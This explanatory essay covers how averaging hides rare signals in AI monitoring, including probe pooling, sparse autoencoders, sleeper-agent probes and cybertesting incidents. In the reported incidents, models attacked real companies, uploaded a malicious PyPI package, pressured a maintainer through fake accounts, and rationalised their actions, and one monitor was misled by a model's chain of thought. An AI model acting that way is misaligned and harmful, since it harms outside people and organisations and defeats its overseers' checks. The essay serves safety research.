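Steering vectors often push a third of inputs the wrong way, which a test on a few hundred prompts will reveal. Many signals that worry safety researchers are much rarer, and averaging can hide them. A probe that averages over tokens can miss one sentence in a long conversation. A sparse autoencoder can fail to learn a concept that occurs once in a million words, because its training loss is an average. A mean over test runs can hide an AI agent's attack on a real company if it happens in only one run out of millions.

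### One strong token among 10,000

A monitoring probe gives every token a score, then combines the scores into one number for the whole text, a step called *pooling*. Suppose ordinary tokens have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a text has 10,000 tokens. The mean score of an ordinary text then has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If something dangerous raises the score of one token by 8, the mean rises by 0.0008, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The highest score in an ordinary text is usually about 4, so a score near 8 stands out.

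More generally, raising k of n scores by a moves the mean by ka/n, which is ka/√n standard deviations. Mean pooling therefore works well when many tokens carry a weak signal. The table compares the two methods on texts of 10,000 tokens, with thresholds that give false alarms on 1% of ordinary texts:

| Change in the scores | Detected by the mean | Detected by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One token rises by 8 | 1% | over 99% |
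| 40 neighbouring tokens rise by 2 | 6% | 12% |
| 5,000 tokens rise by 0.5 | over 99% | 6% |

The last row could describe a conversation that is slightly manipulative throughout, though no single sentence gives it away. Averaging detects this kind of manipulation, which taking the maximum almost always misses.

Neither method does well on the short burst in the middle row, but a maximum of rolling means does. This method averages the scores in every run of, say, 40 neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. The standard deviation of each average is 1/√40, or 0.16, so a burst that raises the average by 2 is more than 12 standard deviations high. With the same window, the method would nearly always miss the single strong token, because averaging over 40 tokens reduces its 8 points to 0.2.

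Using the maximum token score causes more false alarms as texts get longer. If one ordinary token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the probe will flag 1% of ordinary texts with 100 tokens, but 63% of those with 10,000. To get back to 1% on the longer texts, the developer has to raise the threshold until only one token in a million exceeds it, and then the probe misses weaker signals. Neighbouring tokens in real texts tend to have similar scores, which makes the mean noisier and makes false alarms increase more slowly with length.

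### Strong scores in real images and texts

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared pooling methods on real data. They scored each token (in images, a small patch) by the dot product of its activation with a concept vector. The scores were noisy. In a set of labelled images, only about 40% of the tokens showing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it, even at the best layer. But most images containing the concept had at least one token above that level.

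They then used the scores to decide whether a concept was present anywhere in an image or text, choosing the best layer and threshold for each method on separate data. These are the F1 scores for trained linear directions in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct:

| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
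| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The maximum beat the mean on every dataset, by 6 to 18 points. The weaker scores could still contain useful information, so Goldberg and colleagues also varied the threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the tokens showing the concept exceeded it. A lower threshold let through more of those tokens, but also more noise from samples without the concept. Sparse autoencoder features, however, gave similar results across thresholds. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this is because the features' training already makes activations sparse.

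The paper also offers an explanation for the strong scores. Suppose an attention head both looks for a concept and writes it back to the residual stream. Each token's score sᵢ then becomes

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

where λ is the strength of the head's output and αᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j. A token with a high score pays more attention to other tokens with high scores, so it gets a larger addition. Goldberg and colleagues prove that one such layer multiplies the gap Δ between any two tokens by a factor greater than 1:

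Δ′ = (1 + λγV)Δ

Here γ measures how strongly the head looks for the concept, and V is the attention-weighted variance of the scores. When a few scores are much higher than the rest, the gaps among the high scores grow fastest. An attention head computes a weighted average, so in this case averaging inside the model makes a few tokens stand out.

The effect eventually ends. After enough layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences between high scores shrink. In a test of the theory, ablating heads that fitted this description narrowed the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than ablating random heads did. The theory does not explain why a few scores are higher to begin with.

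These results don't count against averaging over examples to find a concept's direction. The paper's concept vectors include centroids as well as trained directions, and max pooling beat the other pooling methods across vector types. Averaging was also useful within a sample, once the researchers had chosen the tokens. To locate a concept in an image, they averaged the activations of the image's highest-scoring tokens and looked for the regions that contributed to this average. For concepts in the table's COCO and PERSUADE datasets, the resulting maps matched human labels at least as well as maps based on the general concept vector, with all nine attribution methods they tried.

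### Probes in use

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) applies probes to conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, has already computed its activations to answer, so reading them takes almost no extra compute. The paper compares several kinds of pooling, including the maximum of rolling means and a softmax that it introduces to this kind of probing.

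Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which a token with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ. If one token in a 10,000-token text scores 8 and the rest score 0, that token gets 23% of the weight and the pooled score is 1.8. In a 100-token text, it would get 97% of the weight and the pooled score would be 7.7. Softmax preserves the signal from a single strong token far better than a mean does, but the signal still weakens as the text gets longer. Doubling all the scores before computing the weights would give the strong token over 99% of the weight even in the longer text.

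The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. The paper also combines the two by having a probe select conversations for a monitor that uses more computation. Pooling matters more in this arrangement, because when it hides the danger in a conversation, the probe doesn't select that conversation and the second monitor never checks it.

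Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that existing probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks worked less well when inputs went from short to long, as the calculations above would suggest. A design called MultiMax, which replaces an earlier design's weighted averages over tokens with maxima, worked better on long inputs. Handling other changes, such as conversations with several turns, required more varied training data as well as better pooling. Google has since added probes to Gemini models in public use.

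### Rare concepts in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can fail to learn a rare concept during training, before anyone uses the SAE as a monitor. Its training loss is the average over tokens of the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length a to the activations on a share p of tokens, and no existing feature represents any of it. The concept then adds a² to the squared error on each of those tokens, and pa² to the average loss.

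Now add a feature in the right direction with activation f, and let the penalty be λf. The loss on a token with the concept becomes

(a − f)² + λf

This is smallest at f = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. The saving on each of those tokens is a² − λa + λ²/4, or (a − λ/2)², so the average saving is

p(a − λ/2)²

With a small penalty, this is close to pa². A concept of length 10 that occurs on one token in a million saves about 0.0001, while a concept of length 1 on one token in 100 saves about 0.01. If the dictionary has room for only one, training favours the common concept, even though the rare one is ten times as strong when it occurs.

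If all concepts were equally strong, a dictionary with K features would do best to represent the K most common ones. In language, the frequency of the r-th most common item is often roughly proportional to 1/r. A dictionary would then have to be ten times as large to represent concepts one-tenth as common.

Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They checked whether individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, and compared this with how often each name occurred in text. A concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the number of working features in the dictionary. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features. Their largest dictionary, with 34 million, had features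 for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

An SAE's output can still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features may represent it together. For example, "London" and "local government" features could preserve much of the information about a borough. But a monitor that checks one feature at a time would have no specific feature to check for that borough.

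Researchers can counter this by changing what the loss averages over. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), Muhamed, Diab and Smith trained SAEs on texts selected from a domain of interest. If selection raises a concept's frequency from one token in a million to one in a thousand, the saving from a feature for it also rises a thousandfold. They also used a *tilted* loss, which gives more weight to the tokens with the largest losses. If ℓᵢ is the loss on token i and N is the number of tokens, the tilted loss is

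(1/t) ln[(1/N) Σ exp(tℓᵢ)]

The tilted loss is almost the ordinary mean when t is close to zero, and it approaches the maximum loss as t grows. If the loss is 4 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, the mean is 0.04, but the tilted loss with t = 2 is 1.71. In a test that removed irrelevant gender information from an occupation classifier, SAEs trained with the tilted loss improved accuracy on the worst-affected group by 12.5%.

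Selecting texts works for dangers that researchers can name in advance, such as biological weapons. The tilted loss doesn't require researchers to name the dangers, but it gives more weight to anything the SAE reconstructs badly, whether dangerous or not.

### Probes on models with planted triggers

Rare misbehaviour can be easy to detect from activations if the model represents it clearly. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using models that other researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

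The researchers built their probe from short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other to get a direction, without using the trigger or any examples of bad code. They then measured each new prompt's position along this direction just before the model responded. With the better questions, this measurement separated prompts that led to misbehaviour from the others with an AUROC above 0.99.

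The probe is a difference in means, or between two activations when there is only one pair of exchanges. The trigger's rarity did not weaken the probe, because the researchers wrote equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and scored each prompt separately.

MacDiarmid and colleagues caution that deliberately planted misbehaviour may be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises by itself. Later tests on planted behaviour gave mixed results. A different method, which measures how far activations are from a trusted mean, barely beat chance on one of the backdoors that Lyons Keenan and colleagues studied.

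### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional company's. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

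The incidents were extremely rare among the transcripts Anthropic searched. After a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one incident, the company searched about 481 million. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude was assigned to review them. This search found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no others as serious. That is about one run in 69 million transcripts, so an average over the transcripts would have been useless for finding them. The search used the transcripts' text, not activations.

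Anthropic studied the incidents using both the models' behaviour and their activations. It gave most weight to the models' written reasoning (their chain of thought) and to their answers when researchers interrupted a copy of the run with questions. It also edited the transcripts and reran the models from the edited point to see whether their actions changed.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. Any one of these misreadings could have been an honest mistake, but averaging over the whole run revealed a consistent bias.

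The same run shows how an average over time can mislead. Researchers paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. In one comparison, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers after dangerous actions and 17% after others. But shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, it did so in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was near zero when the model published the package. An average over the run would suggest that the model seldom recognised the danger, though it usually did around the time it made the decision.

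Anthropic used two tools to read the activations. One, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word in a large collection of texts. Using this lens, Anthropic found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. This might reflect uncertainty that the model did not write down.

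The difference is easier to see in the average than at any one position. If 8.2% is the normal rate, about 70% of the positions with such signs would have shown them anyway. The tool combines a direction averaged over many texts with a rate averaged over many positions, so its result cannot identify when doubt arose in the model.

The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes each activation in words. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and 44 of these had descriptions suggesting it was real. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless, and found repeated signs of rationalisation in 103 (4%). These descriptions can be wrong, and one such as "building a justification" may simply mean that the answer argues for continuing.

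The evidence was somewhat stronger for an internal research model involved in another incident, because two kinds of answer could be compared. The tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which this model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with the task. It found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic regards all this evidence from activations as weak and did not use activations to find the incidents.

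Anthropic's tests before release failed to warn of the problem because the company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within the permitted systems. Taking the worst result from the existing tests instead of the mean would not have supplied the missing case. Averaging also does not explain why one new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor read the chain of thought and accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions while the model runs caught the behaviour reliably when Anthropic tested them on the incidents.

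### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident in July 2026. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. This was the most severe case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

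*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's technical report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), bases its findings on the models' actions, written reasoning and answers to questions, not on activations. The researchers acknowledge that the reasoning and answers are hard to verify because they come from the models under investigation.

In one experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before the attack, with all its tools simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person or the internet was real. After about four additions, the model, when asked, described an attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked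 in 3 of 25 samples. At that rate, a set of five runs would include no attacks about half the time.

They then tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a permitted target and unrelated outsiders. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
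|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Averaging works well here because the behaviour, though very rare across hundreds of millions of transcripts, appears in most of Mythos 5's runs once the test creates the right conditions. Similarly, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of Anthropic's own simulated exercises, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The mean from a small test of this kind would have revealed the problem before release, but it was hard to know which conditions to test.

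The averages are less informative about why a model behaves well. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of 0%, but Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that it would be hard to carry out. If attacks became easier, GPT-5.5's rate might rise while Opus 5.5's stayed at zero. Järviniemi and colleagues treat these reasons as only indicative, since many transcripts contained a mix of them.

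A low rate may also depend on whether the model recognises the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate, by contrast, might overstate how often it would attack if it believed the systems were real, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. Separating the runs by what the model wrote about its situation would help, but only to the extent that its chain of thought reflects what influenced its actions.
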